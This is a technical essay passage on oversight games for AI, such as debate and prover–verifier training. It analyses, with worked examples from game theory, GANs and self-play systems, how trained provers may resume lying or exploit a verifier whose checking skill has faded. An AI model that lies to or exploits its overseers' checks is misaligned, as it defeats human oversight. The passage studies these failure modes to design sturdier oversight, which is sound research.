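At equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent between its two options. If the checker checks with probability c, a lie earns (1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c on average, which equals the honest payoff of 0 when c is 20%. If the prover lies with probability ℓ, the checker loses ℓ on average by not checking and 0.2 by checking, so ℓ is also 20%.

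Economists call this an inspection game and use it to study crime and policing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses it under replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights. The rates of crime and inspection move around closed loops, and their averages over a loop equal the equilibrium rates. With the payoffs above and two equally fast learners, if a run starts with 50% lying and 50% checking, the lying rate swings between about 87% and 0.03%. When lying is at its lowest, the checker checks 20% of claims and that rate is falling, so lying is about to increase again.

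Harsher punishment does not reduce lying at equilibrium, which is the game's "central paradox." If the prover lost 9 instead of 4 when caught lying, the checker would check 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the prover would still lie 20% of the time. The rate of lying depends only on the checker's payoffs, so halving the amount the checker loses by checking would halve that rate. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's plotted examples, very large penalties also make the swings wider, with crime peaking close to 100%.

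Chance can end the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy more successful peers, and eventually one strategy in each group dies out. Crime almost always disappears when the penalty is very large or barely exceeds the gain from crime, but it can take over at penalties in between. A lost strategy can't return because no one is left to copy. A neural network, however, seldom assigns any behaviour a probability of exactly zero, so a trained prover that stops lying can probably start again.

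### Rotation and forgetting

If checking is free, the checker never does worse by checking, and does equally well either way if the prover is honest. Complete honesty is then an equilibrium with any check rate c of at least 20%, because a lie earns 1 − 5c, which is zero or less at those rates.

The payoffs alone no longer produce a cycle. Whenever the prover lies, the checker has a reason to check more, and it never has a reason to check less. Lying dies out, and the check rate then stays where it is. But the checker is then no longer rewarded for keeping its skill, and if its check rate drifts below 20%, lying again gives the prover a higher payoff than honesty.

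For example, suppose the check rate starts at 60% and loses 1% of its value at each update, perhaps because the network is learning other things. It passes 20% after about 110 updates. If lies have become one in a million by then, it will take at least another 138 updates at a step size of 0.1 for them to make up half of the prover's play. An observer who tracks only the honesty rate would see almost perfect honesty for most of those 138 updates.

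Cycles of lying can therefore arise through rotation or forgetting. In rotation, the payoffs lead the checker to stop checking because the effort outweighs the benefit. This happens even to a learner with perfect memory. In forgetting, the payoffs give the checker no incentive to stop, but they don't maintain its skill either, and something outside the game erodes that skill. Rewarding the checker for catching lies that the current prover no longer tells could prevent forgetting. Rotation is harder to remove because the equilibrium itself includes lying.

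The 2018 scenario is a case of forgetting, at least if rebuttal carries no penalty. It can be modeled as a zero-sum debate with three moves: truth with the ability to rebut, truth without it, and a lie. Truth with rebuttal earns 0.4 against the lie, truth without rebuttal earns −0.4, and the two kinds of truth tie. If t₁ and t₂ now stand for the two debaters' probabilities of playing truth with rebuttal, the product t₁t₂ rises whenever either debater lies and otherwise stays the same. The payoffs never push debaters away from truth with rebuttal, but they also don't pull back a debater who has drifted to truth without it.

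Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) show in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* when learning converges to a given set of moves for each player. Learners who start close to mixtures of those moves stay close and converge to them if and only if the set is "closed under better replies", meaning that a player who switches to a move outside it always loses something. If truth could take several forms that all beat every lie, the set of those forms would pass this test. Learners might keep changing their style of argument, but they would stay honest. Truth with rebuttal alone fails the test, because a debater loses nothing by dropping the rebuttal. Adding truth without rebuttal to the set does not help, because a debater can then gain by lying, so the smallest set that passes includes the lie.

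Even in a zero-sum game, a small penalty for challenging honest claims can change the dynamics from forgetting to rotation. Suppose the lying-and-checking game is zero-sum, and a checker who challenges an honest claim loses 0.2 to the prover. At equilibrium, the prover lies about 4% of the time and the checker checks about 19% of the time. A judge who marks down needless objections could create such a penalty, and so could a word limit that makes debaters choose between objecting and supporting their own answer.

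### What lasting oscillation would reveal

Measuring regret can show whether the judge or the learner is responsible for an oscillation. Suppose that a game is zero-sum, that no equilibrium strategy ever lies, and that both learners' average regret goes to zero. By the average-policy theorem, their average strategies then approach the set of equilibrium strategies, so the share of lies in those averages must go to zero. That share is the same as the share of lies over the whole run.

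Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, note that in a zero-sum game the two players' regrets add up exactly to the "duality gap", which is the combined exploitability of their average strategies. In the first game above, this gives a concrete bound. The gap is at least what truth would gain against each side's average strategy, so

0.4 × (first debater's share of lies + second debater's share of lies) ≤ sum of the two regrets.

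If each debater has an average regret of 0.01, their shares of lies add up to at most 5%. If truth beat lies only 51% of the time, the factor would be 0.02 instead of 0.4, and the limit would be 100% for the same regrets.

Lies may still return in bursts, as long as the bursts take up a shrinking fraction of training. If the fraction stays the same, at least one assumption is false. Either some equilibrium of the game involves lying, which is a problem with the judge's payoffs, or a learner is accumulating regret.

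An experimenter could match a fixed debater that tells the truth and can rebut lies against every saved checkpoint of the opponent. If it does better on average than the learner did during training, the learner has regret, as it would after forgetting how to rebut. In the game where the judge's verdicts form a loop, always telling the truth would earn zero over a full cycle, the same as the learner earned. If no other fixed strategy does better either, the judge's payoffs cause the cycling. In practice, nobody can try every strategy that a large network could play, so this test can reveal regret but cannot rule it out. The judge and the learner may also both contribute to the cycling.

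The diagnostic applies only to zero-sum games, because the theorem behind it relies on the two players' payoffs summing to zero. When both players can receive high payoffs at once, those payoffs can hide bad choices, even the constant use of strictly dominated moves.

This can happen in a prover–verifier game with two solution formats. The verifier earns 1 if it expects the format that the prover uses, and 0 otherwise. The prover earns the same if its solution is honest, and 1/3 less in either case if it is dishonest. The prover does better by being honest in either format, so every equilibrium is honest. Suppose that both players alternate between the formats in step, and that every solution is dishonest. The prover earns 2/3 per round. If it had always given honest solutions in a single format, it would have matched the verifier only half the time and earned an average of 1/2. It therefore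 has no regret, although it lies in every round. Multiplicative weights would avoid this outcome, because honesty in the same format scores higher in every round, but the absence of regret alone does not rule it out.

Many prover–verifier games also fail the diagnostic's other condition, because they have uninformative equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover. In the lying-and-checking game above, average play matches the equilibrium even though the game is not zero-sum, but designers can't count on this in other games.

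Irving and colleagues kept debate zero-sum for a different reason. If both debaters were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on statements that are consistent but false, because nobody can define honesty in advance. A zero-sum game gives each debater a reason to expose the other, and it also keeps the regret diagnostic valid.

### Taking turns

In the lying-and-checking game, the players mix because they choose at the same time. The checker must decide whether to check before knowing whether the prover has lied. If it could recognise lies before deciding, it would challenge every lie and no honest claim, and the prover would never gain by lying.

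Turn-based debate has this structure if both debaters know the facts. Each sees everything said so far, so the argument phase is a game of perfect information, like chess or Go. Every finite game of this kind has an optimal strategy that involves no randomness. One can find it by working backward: the last speaker picks the best closing statement for each possible debate so far, the previous speaker picks the best statement given that reply, and so on back to the opening.

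Irving and colleagues also consider a version in which the debaters make their statements simultaneously, so that neither has the advantage of speaking first or last. They warn that this version may be noisier or harder to learn, because the debaters must find a general Nash equilibrium, which can require mixing, rather than optimal play. Holding two debates with the roles swapped also removes the advantage without simultaneous moves, but it gives the judge twice as much to read. They add that taking turns may not be enough to avoid mixing, because limits on a model's capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information, since a debater that cannot work out whether a claim is false is in much the same position as the checker.

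In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters take turns arguing but choose their answers simultaneously, so the answering phase can still form a loop like the one in the second game. Letting one debater answer first would remove the need to mix strategies but would not produce honest play in that game. If the first debater tells the truth, the second replies with lie B, and if the first chooses lie B, the second replies with lie A. Either way, the second debater lies and wins 60% of the debates.

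Kovařík and Carey study a simpler game, "feature debate", in which debaters never need to randomize their answers to play optimally. The question's answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on many features of the world. Debaters take turns revealing features, always truthfully, and the judge updates a belief about the answer. A debater's score is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's is. When one debater argues for a high number and the other for a low one, the final belief may depend on who speaks first. Every answer between the beliefs reached under the two speaking orders is optimal.

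If that range is wide, debaters can drift within it without lowering their payoffs. In an extreme case, the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and the judge expects nearly all unrevealed features to be 0. Each newly revealed 1 then flips the judge's confident belief to its opposite. Whoever speaks last wins, every answer from 0 to 1 is optimal, and the debaters have no incentive to answer truthfully. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether swapping the order of speakers changes the payoffs a lot. If it does, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

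When the features are independent pieces of evidence, the order does not matter and the range shrinks to a single answer. Any other answer loses by its distance from that one, so the equilibrium is strict and attracts learners. The answer they settle on may still be wrong, because the debate ends after a fixed number of arguments. If one side has more evidence left over than the other, the judge's final belief is off by the difference.

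Taking turns can remove one source of rotation, but debaters can still forget how to answer lies. An honest optimal strategy includes a reply to every possible lie, but debaters never use those replies against an honest opponent.

Another way to avoid mixing is for the checker to commit credibly to a checking rate in advance. If it checks 20% of claims, the prover gains nothing by lying, and a slightly higher rate makes honesty strictly better. When the prover is honest, the checker loses about 0.04 per round on average, compared with 0.2 at the original equilibrium. In a related model with a limited number of inspections, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector who can commit to its equilibrium mixture ensures legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

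### What doubly-efficient debate guarantees

The original theory of debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, but a real honest debater might know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. Debater A claims that a long computation, which may consult human judgement, ends in "yes". Debater B disputes this, and a verifier with much less time decides.

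Their definition attaches probabilities to completeness and soundness:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest B keeps A's probability of winning to at most s, whatever A does.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. The guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, while the honest side needs only polynomial time.

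In the simplest case, human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. A writes out the whole computation, B disputes one step, and the verifier checks only that step. The honest side always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0.

If human judgement varies, A also states how likely each result is. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and A excludes a study as flawed. A estimates that three quarters of people would agree that the study is flawed. If B objects, human raters judge whether it is flawed, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. In this version c is 3/5 and s is 2/5. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation, as long as small errors in judgement cannot add up to a large change in the final answer.

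These results bound the value of the game, which is A's probability of winning at equilibrium. It is at least c if the claim is true and at most s if it is false. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the verdict is right with probability at least 3/5 at every equilibrium. If each verdict is independently right 60% of the time, repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 98%.

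The game's value does not determine how learners behave on the way to equilibrium, or whether they stay there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the debaters by self-play on this zero-sum game but do not prove that self-play will find the honest strategies. They do show that an efficient honest strategy exists for the learner to find. Some computations have no record short enough for people to check in full, and for those a dishonest debater may still be able to hide a flaw. They take up that problem in a later protocol, prover–estimator debate.

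B could also still forget how to object well. When A's claim is true and an honest A always wins, B loses whatever it does, so such debates give B no reason to keep objecting well. B has to practise on false claims. In one version of the method, A proposes its own solutions, so an A that has become honest may stop making false claims and leave B without this practice. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust A's output as long as B does not point out a flaw, which is safe only if B would still notice one.

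The guarantees also assume that the human judgements are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold when those judgements are wrong on some questions. A judge who prefers lie B to the truth makes this kind of error, and the value of the game then no longer guarantees a correct verdict.

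## Oscillation in generative adversarial networks

The cycles described so far come from games with a few moves or a few numbers. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, put two neural networks in a similar contest. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. If both networks are powerful enough, then at the only equilibrium the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator cannot tell generated images from real ones.

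A generator is in much the same position as the sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues. The discriminator learns partly from the generator's output, just as the verifier learns partly from the sneaky prover's. A GAN has no counterpart to the helpful prover, because every generated image is a fake.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the GAN to one parameter per network. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, where a higher score means that the point is more likely to be fake. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

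L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose θ starts positive. The discriminator raises its slope ψ to give the generated point a higher score, and this slope pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ is largest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, which pushes θ back up past 0.

With infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate −ψf′(ψθ) and ψ at the rate θf′(ψθ). These are the rates of the xy game multiplied by f′(ψθ). This shared factor changes the speed but not the path, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the point (θ, ψ) moves on a circle.

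Near the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0, f′(ψθ) is about 1/2. The Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the two rates respond to small changes in θ and ψ, then has rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0) and eigenvalues ±i/2. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which small deviations grow or shrink, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. The real part here is zero, which could still allow very slow convergence because eigenvalues describe only a linear approximation, but θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the system cannot converge to the equilibrium from any other starting point.

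When θ = 0, the real and generated points coincide and L no longer depends on ψ, so the discriminator receives no gradient that would flatten its slope. Any remaining slope pushes the generator away from the correct value, which causes the instability.

A gradient penalty gives the discriminator such a reason by subtracting γψ²/2 from its score. The rate of change of ψ becomes θf′(ψθ) − γψ, and θ² + ψ² now changes at the rate −2γψ², so the players lose distance whenever the slope is not zero. The eigenvalues become

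−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have a negative real part. With γ = 0.2, each lap near the equilibrium ends about 28% as far from it as it began. The rotation disappears at γ = 1, and larger values slow convergence because one eigenvalue moves back towards zero. The penalty has to pull the slope towards zero. WGAN-GP, a popular alternative, pulls it towards 1 and fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN.

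Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to GANs in general. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium, takes small enough steps, and penalises the discriminator's gradient on either real or generated data. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Training can also converge without a penalty. Earlier work proved that it does so locally when the data spread over the whole space of possible inputs, but natural images probably occupy a much thinner part of that space, as the single point does in the Dirac-GAN.

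### Generators that move from mode to mode

A larger GAN can cycle through recognisable strategies. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one on points from eight tight clusters, or modes, spaced evenly around a circle. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, enough to cover all eight modes, but it produced points from only one at a time. It moved around the circle from mode to mode and never settled.

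Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to put all its samples on the single point the discriminator rates as most real. The discriminator then learns to classify samples there as fake and rates another mode as more real, so the generator moves to that mode. Metz and colleagues liken this to rock–paper–scissors. In their example, the equilibrium is a mixture of eight modes, but the generator produces them one at a time. A generator that drew handwritten digits column by column also cycled through blobs that resembled digits.

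One proposed remedy, unrolling, computes the generator's update as if the discriminator had already taken several more learning steps. Moving all samples to one mode no longer appears to give the generator an advantage once the discriminator has reacted, so the generator spreads its samples out. With ten unrolled steps, it covered all eight modes and continued to cover them. The computation needed for each update grows in proportion to the number of unrolled steps.

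Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by combining three handwritten digits in one image. With a discriminator a quarter of the standard size, the generator covered about 31 modes without unrolling and 327 with ten unrolling steps. With a discriminator half the standard size, it covered 628 without unrolling and 817 with ten steps. These counts measure how many modes the generator covered at one moment, not whether it moved between them. The researchers had to shrink the networks to make the generator miss modes, because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 without unrolling.

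Metz and colleagues also report a negative result that is relevant to the opponent pool Irving and colleagues later suggested for debate. When they trained the generator against several past discriminators at once, using the most recent ones brought no visible improvement, and using five saved further apart made training less stable. They suspect that the generator exploited regions where the older discriminators had never been trained, and that newer discriminators then overcompensated.

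### Rotation in trained networks

These examples did not show whether GANs also rotate when trained on realistic images. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested two common types of GAN on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They took the best-performing weights from each run and examined the gradients around them in two ways. First, they drew a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones and measured the angle between this line and the two networks' combined gradient. The gradient points along the line if the networks are only attracted to the end point, and across it if they rotate around that point. Second, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian, as in the Dirac-GAN analysis.

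Both measures showed rotation for every dataset and both types of GAN. In most cases the eigenvalues also indicated attraction, so networks that started nearby would spiral inwards. Plain gradient descent was unstable even on the two bell curves. The measurements show rotational forces near selected end points, but they do not trace a complete cycle during training.

Berard and colleagues also found that the end points were not Nash equilibria. In every case they examined, the generator could still have lowered its loss against a fixed discriminator. It was at a saddle point, where its loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and it stayed there only because the discriminator would respond to any move. The images were still good, and Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

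The distinction matters more in an oversight game. If a prover and a verifier ended training at such a point, the prover could behave stably and produce mostly correct solutions. But if a developer then froze the verifier and kept training the prover, the prover might move towards solutions that exploit the verifier. Stable training is therefore weak evidence for the claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that debaters have reached an approximate equilibrium.

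### What weight averaging gained

If a generator circles a good solution, the average of its weights may be closer to that solution than its latest weights are. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, tested this by keeping a running average of the weights during training without using it in the updates. After each step, the average becomes β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current weights. With β = 0.9999, it covers roughly the last 10,000 steps. They compared it with a uniform average of all weights from step 100,000 onwards.

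The table gives their results as Fréchet Inception distances (FID), which compare statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Latest weights | Running average | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 12.56 | 16.59 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 19.64 | 26.11 |
| ImageNet, at 32 × 32 pixels | 24.59 | 21.83 | 26.77 |

Yazıcı and colleagues scored the networks every 10,000 steps and reported each method's best score, so the running average beat even the best single checkpoint they measured. The uniform average did worse as it covered more of the run. They think the generator moves between different regions of weight space, and that averaging across regions mixes incompatible networks.

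Other observations suggest that the generators kept changing their output during training. On a grid of 16 clusters, the generator without averaging dropped some modes and later recovered them while dropping others. In a model of faces, the same noise input produced faces with different attributes at different checkpoints, although the composition stayed similar. But the better scores do not prove that the generators were cycling, because averaging also smooths out random noise from training and has long helped networks that have no opponent.

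Yazıcı and colleagues prove that in the xy game a running average shrinks the cycle but does not remove it. Longer cycles shrink less. With β = 0.9999, a cycle of 628 steps shrinks to about 1% of its size, but one of 63,000 steps shrinks only to about 71%. This result does not establish whether averaging would help debaters and provers, since it would have to preserve their honesty as well as the quality of their output.

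### How researchers stabilised adversarial training

Gradient penalties also proved useful for models much larger than the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues used one to train a generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on faces at a resolution of 1024 × 1024. Without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image. The widely used StyleGAN series adopted the gradient penalty on real data.

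In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) showed that this penalty is not always enough. On the dataset with 1,000 combinations of digits, training diverged early when they penalised the discriminator's gradient only on real images. Penalising it on generated images as well made training stable, but the generator still covered only 693 of the combinations. It covered all 1,000 once the discriminator scored each generated image relative to a real one. Their proof guarantees convergence with either penalty alone, but only near the equilibrium, so it does not rule out divergence at the start of training.

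GANs can now train at a large scale. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with a one-step generator trained for 60 epochs. But keeping training stable still takes work. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN with a standard transformer, and it diverged. They attribute much of the difficulty to the generator drifting among the infinitely many assignments of images to noise inputs that the discriminator scores equally well. They add a loss term that penalizes the distance between each noise input and its image, which singles out one assignment. With this term and gradient penalties, they reached an FID of 2.38 with one-step generation.

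Lin and colleagues write that GANs fell out of favour because they were unstable and hard to scale, and that many fast image generators now use adversarial training as a final refinement. Cycling no longer prevents good results, and recent papers report divergence, lost variety and drift more often than cycling. The success of adversarial training depends on choosing the right loss, penalties and architecture, and designers of oversight games cannot assume that the same choices will work in those games.

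### How far the analogy goes

A generator receives more detailed feedback than a debater, because the discriminator's gradient passes back through the image and indicates how to change each pixel. A judge's verdict is a single reward for a whole argument, and training can only raise or lower the probability of arguments the debater has tried. This difference does not remove rotation, since multiplicative weights also cycles and uses only payoffs. It probably changes the pace of rotation, because verdicts are noisy and training cannot reinforce a lie that the debater never tries.

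The gradient penalty has no direct counterpart for text, because text changes word by word and the verifier's score therefore has no slope with respect to it. The reason for the penalty may still apply. A verifier that sees only correct solutions might keep a slight preference for long ones, and nothing in its reward would correct this as long as it accepts them all. Provers would then have a reason to favour length over correctness. Designers with an answer key could penalise the verifier for scoring equally correct solutions differently.

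Language models also start from a pretrained model, usually with a KL penalty that keeps them close to it, whereas the GANs of Metz, Berard and Yazıcı and their colleagues started from random weights. The Dirac-GAN gives a rough idea of what such a penalty could do. Suppose we add a penalty of κ(θ − θ₀)²/2 to the generator's loss, where θ₀ is a reference value. At equilibrium θ is still 0, because the discriminator's slope offsets the pull towards θ₀. The eigenvalues show that nearby paths move towards this equilibrium if κθ₀² is below 1 and away from it if κθ₀² is above 1. In this toy case, the penalty steadies training when it is modest and the starting point is good, but a strong pull towards a bad starting point destabilises it.

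The closest parallel in image generation is adversarial training of a model that is already good. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved a trained image generator's FID from 8.26 to 3.63 with ten passes of adversarial training through the data. Ten more passes of its original training instead gave an FID of 8.64. They trained the discriminator along with the generator because a generator can learn to exploit a fixed one. The improvement suggests that starting from a good model makes adversarial training more manageable, at least in short runs, although the generator had no penalty for moving away from its starting point.

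The largest difference is that a GAN's discriminator has a fixed set of real images as its reference for what is correct throughout training. Prover–verifier games with an answer key have a similar reference, but debate on questions without known answers does not. In debate, the judge may also be fixed while two similar debaters learn, so evidence about a learning discriminator applies more directly to prover–verifier games.

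A change of mode also does not correspond to a change in honesty. A generator that switches from drawing threes to drawing sevens has lost variety, but each image may be as good as before. In an oversight game, the harmful switch is from correct solutions to persuasive errors, and the GAN experiments have no equivalent. They do show that networks can abandon a strategy and return to it when the opponent's response makes it effective again.

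Mescheder and colleagues found no measure that reliably detects nonconvergence in high-dimensional problems, even with real images for comparison, and they assessed convergence on two-dimensional data instead. FID can still compare any checkpoint's images with real ones, but experimenters have no such reference for honesty in debate and prover–verifier games.

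## Cycling and forgetting in agents trained by self-play

Cycling is easier to detect in a program that plays games than in a GAN, because a researcher can match the program's latest version against all the earlier ones and count the wins. Few projects have published such counts, but the designers of several large systems expected plain self-play to cause forgetting and designed their training to reduce that risk.

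### Opponent pools in Go and Dota 2

Silver, Huang and colleagues described the first AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They began with a network that imitated human experts and improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself, chosen at random from a pool. They added a new version to the pool every 500 training steps. The pool was meant to keep the network from adapting too closely to its current self. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated humans.

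AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, trained by having its best version so far play against itself rather than against a pool of opponents. A new version replaced the best one after winning at least 55% of 400 games against it. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played its latest version against itself. The 55% rule could reject a version that had become worse, but it could not detect a cycle, because each version in a cycle beats the one before it. Both programs still became far stronger than any human player.

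It probably helped that Go players take turns and see the whole board, so optimal play requires no randomness. It probably also helped that both programs search through continuations before each move, which lets them work out a reply to a bad strategy even if they have not met it for a long time. A debater trained without search depends more on what its weights retain.

Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, lacks the first of these features. Both teams act at once, and each sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, the program that beat the reigning world champions that year. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The designers included past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide range of opponents because it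 needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

Each past version i has a score q_i, and the program plays against it with a probability p_i proportional to exp(q_i). Every 10 training iterations, the current version joins the pool of past versions with a score equal to the highest in the pool. When the current version beats opponent i, the opponent's score falls by η/(N·p_i), where N is the pool size and η is 0.01. When the current version loses, the opponent's score stays the same.

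Dividing by p_i compensates for the fact that some opponents rarely appear. If the current version beats opponent i with probability w_i, that opponent's score falls on average by

p_i · w_i · η/(N·p_i) = ηw_i/N

per game against the pool. Suppose two opponents start with equal scores, and the current version always beats the first but beats the second only half the time. After 200 games per pool member, the second opponent's score is 1 higher than the first's, and it appears about 2.7 times as often.

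Practice therefore shifts towards opponents that the current version still struggles to beat. However, scores never rise, so an old version with a very low score returns only when the other scores have fallen far enough, even if the current version has forgotten how to beat it. Such a pool could respond slowly to the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared, in which a lie disappears for a long time and then works again.

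The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) credits OpenAI Five's mixture of latest and past versions as opponents with preventing strategy collapse. But OpenAI's description of its self-play method includes no comparison with training against only the latest version. OpenAI Five's success shows that training with this mixture can produce a very strong agent, but not how much the past versions contributed.

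### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the game's strategies as cyclic and naive self-play as inadequate for it. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), warns that an agent playing itself may end up "chasing its tail" if it keeps improving but forgets how to beat an earlier version of itself.

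DeepMind's answer was a league with three kinds of agent, summarised in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to use, play against themselves and a pool of past agents of every kind, and they never restart. Main exploiters play only against main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters play against the whole pool to find weaknesses that its members share. Once a main exploiter wins often enough or reaches a time limit, a frozen copy of it joins the pool and the exploiter restarts from a network that imitates human players. League exploiters restart only some of the time.

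Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole pool. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. Within the pool, the agents met difficult opponents more often. One rule that does this weights each opponent by (1 − w)², where w is the agent's probability of beating it. An opponent that the agent beats 50% of the time then appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

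Vinyals and colleagues compared these training methods in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and only main agents. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of about 1,519, and an even mixture of self-play and past opponents reached about 1,540. At those ratings, the mixture agent would be expected to beat the self-play agent in only 53% of games. The methods differed much more in forgetting. The self-play agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions was about 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture agent.

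The two agents had nearly equal ratings, although one of them lost more often than it won against one of its predecessors. An honesty rate could likewise fail to reflect a forgotten skill. Training only against past versions, chosen evenly, also limited forgetting, but the resulting agent was rated nearly 400 points lower than the one trained with the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiters to the league raised the main agent's rating from about 1,540 to about 1,824, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the agent trained without them.

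DeepMind (2019) used the Nash distribution of the league, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit, for its first matches against professionals in December 2018. By October 2019, one main agent for each of the game's three races ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Exploiters need a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports an attempt to rebuild the league with far fewer resources. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's took more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and the gap grew as training went on. In debate, a newly started liar could likewise have too little training to find an experienced opponent's weaknesses, in which case its failure would be weak evidence that the opponent has none.

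### Separating progress from cycles

A rating reduces an agent's results to one number, so it cannot represent a loop. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues showed how to separate the part of the results that a rating can represent from the loops. Their method starts from a cross-play matrix, a table of every agent's results against every other agent.

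Let A_ij be the margin of agent i over agent j, meaning its win rate minus its loss rate. Agent i's strength r_i is the average of its margins over all n agents, including a margin of zero against itself. The difference r_i − r_j is the transitive part of the result, which a ranking can explain. The remainder, A_ij − (r_i − r_j), is the cyclic part. Each agent's cyclic margins add up to zero, so any cyclic advantage over some opponents is offset by an equal total disadvantage against others.

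For example, suppose checkpoint 2 beats checkpoint 1 in 80% of games, checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 2 in 80%, and checkpoint 1 beats checkpoint 3 in 65%. The strengths are

- r₁ = (−0.6 + 0.3)/3 = −0.1
- r₂ = (0.6 − 0.6)/3 = 0
- r₃ = (0.6 − 0.3)/3 = 0.1

and the results split as follows.

| Match | Win rate | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
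| 3 against 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 against 3 | 65% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

There is some progress, since checkpoint 3 has the best average, but most of each win comes from the cycle. The cyclic part accounts for 0.75 of the 0.81 total of the three squared margins, or about 93%. Comparing each checkpoint only with its predecessor would therefore make progress look much faster than it is.

A cyclic part can appear even when there is no loop. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 98.8% of the time, as Elo ratings would predict. The agents are clearly ordered, but their margins are 0.8, 0.8 and about 0.98, and the first two do not add up to the third, as they would if each margin were a difference in strength. The split then yields a cyclic part of about 0.2 only because win rates cannot exceed 100%. Using log odds instead of margins removes this artefact,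 since odds of 9 to 1 and 9 to 1 multiply to give the 81 to 1 that Elo predicts for A against C.

The result also depends on which agents are in the table. If an experimenter saved checkpoints only from a short stretch of a long cycle, each might beat all the earlier ones, and the cyclic part would be small. If the table included many nearly identical copies of checkpoint 1, checkpoint 2 would appear stronger than checkpoint 3.

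### Where cycles are widest

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues used such tables to study how common loops are at different levels of skill. They argue that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in loops. The top is widest in the middle, where players have different strengths and blind spots. It narrows towards the upper end, where a strong opponent can exploit all but a few strategies, and towards the lower end, where players lose to almost everyone.

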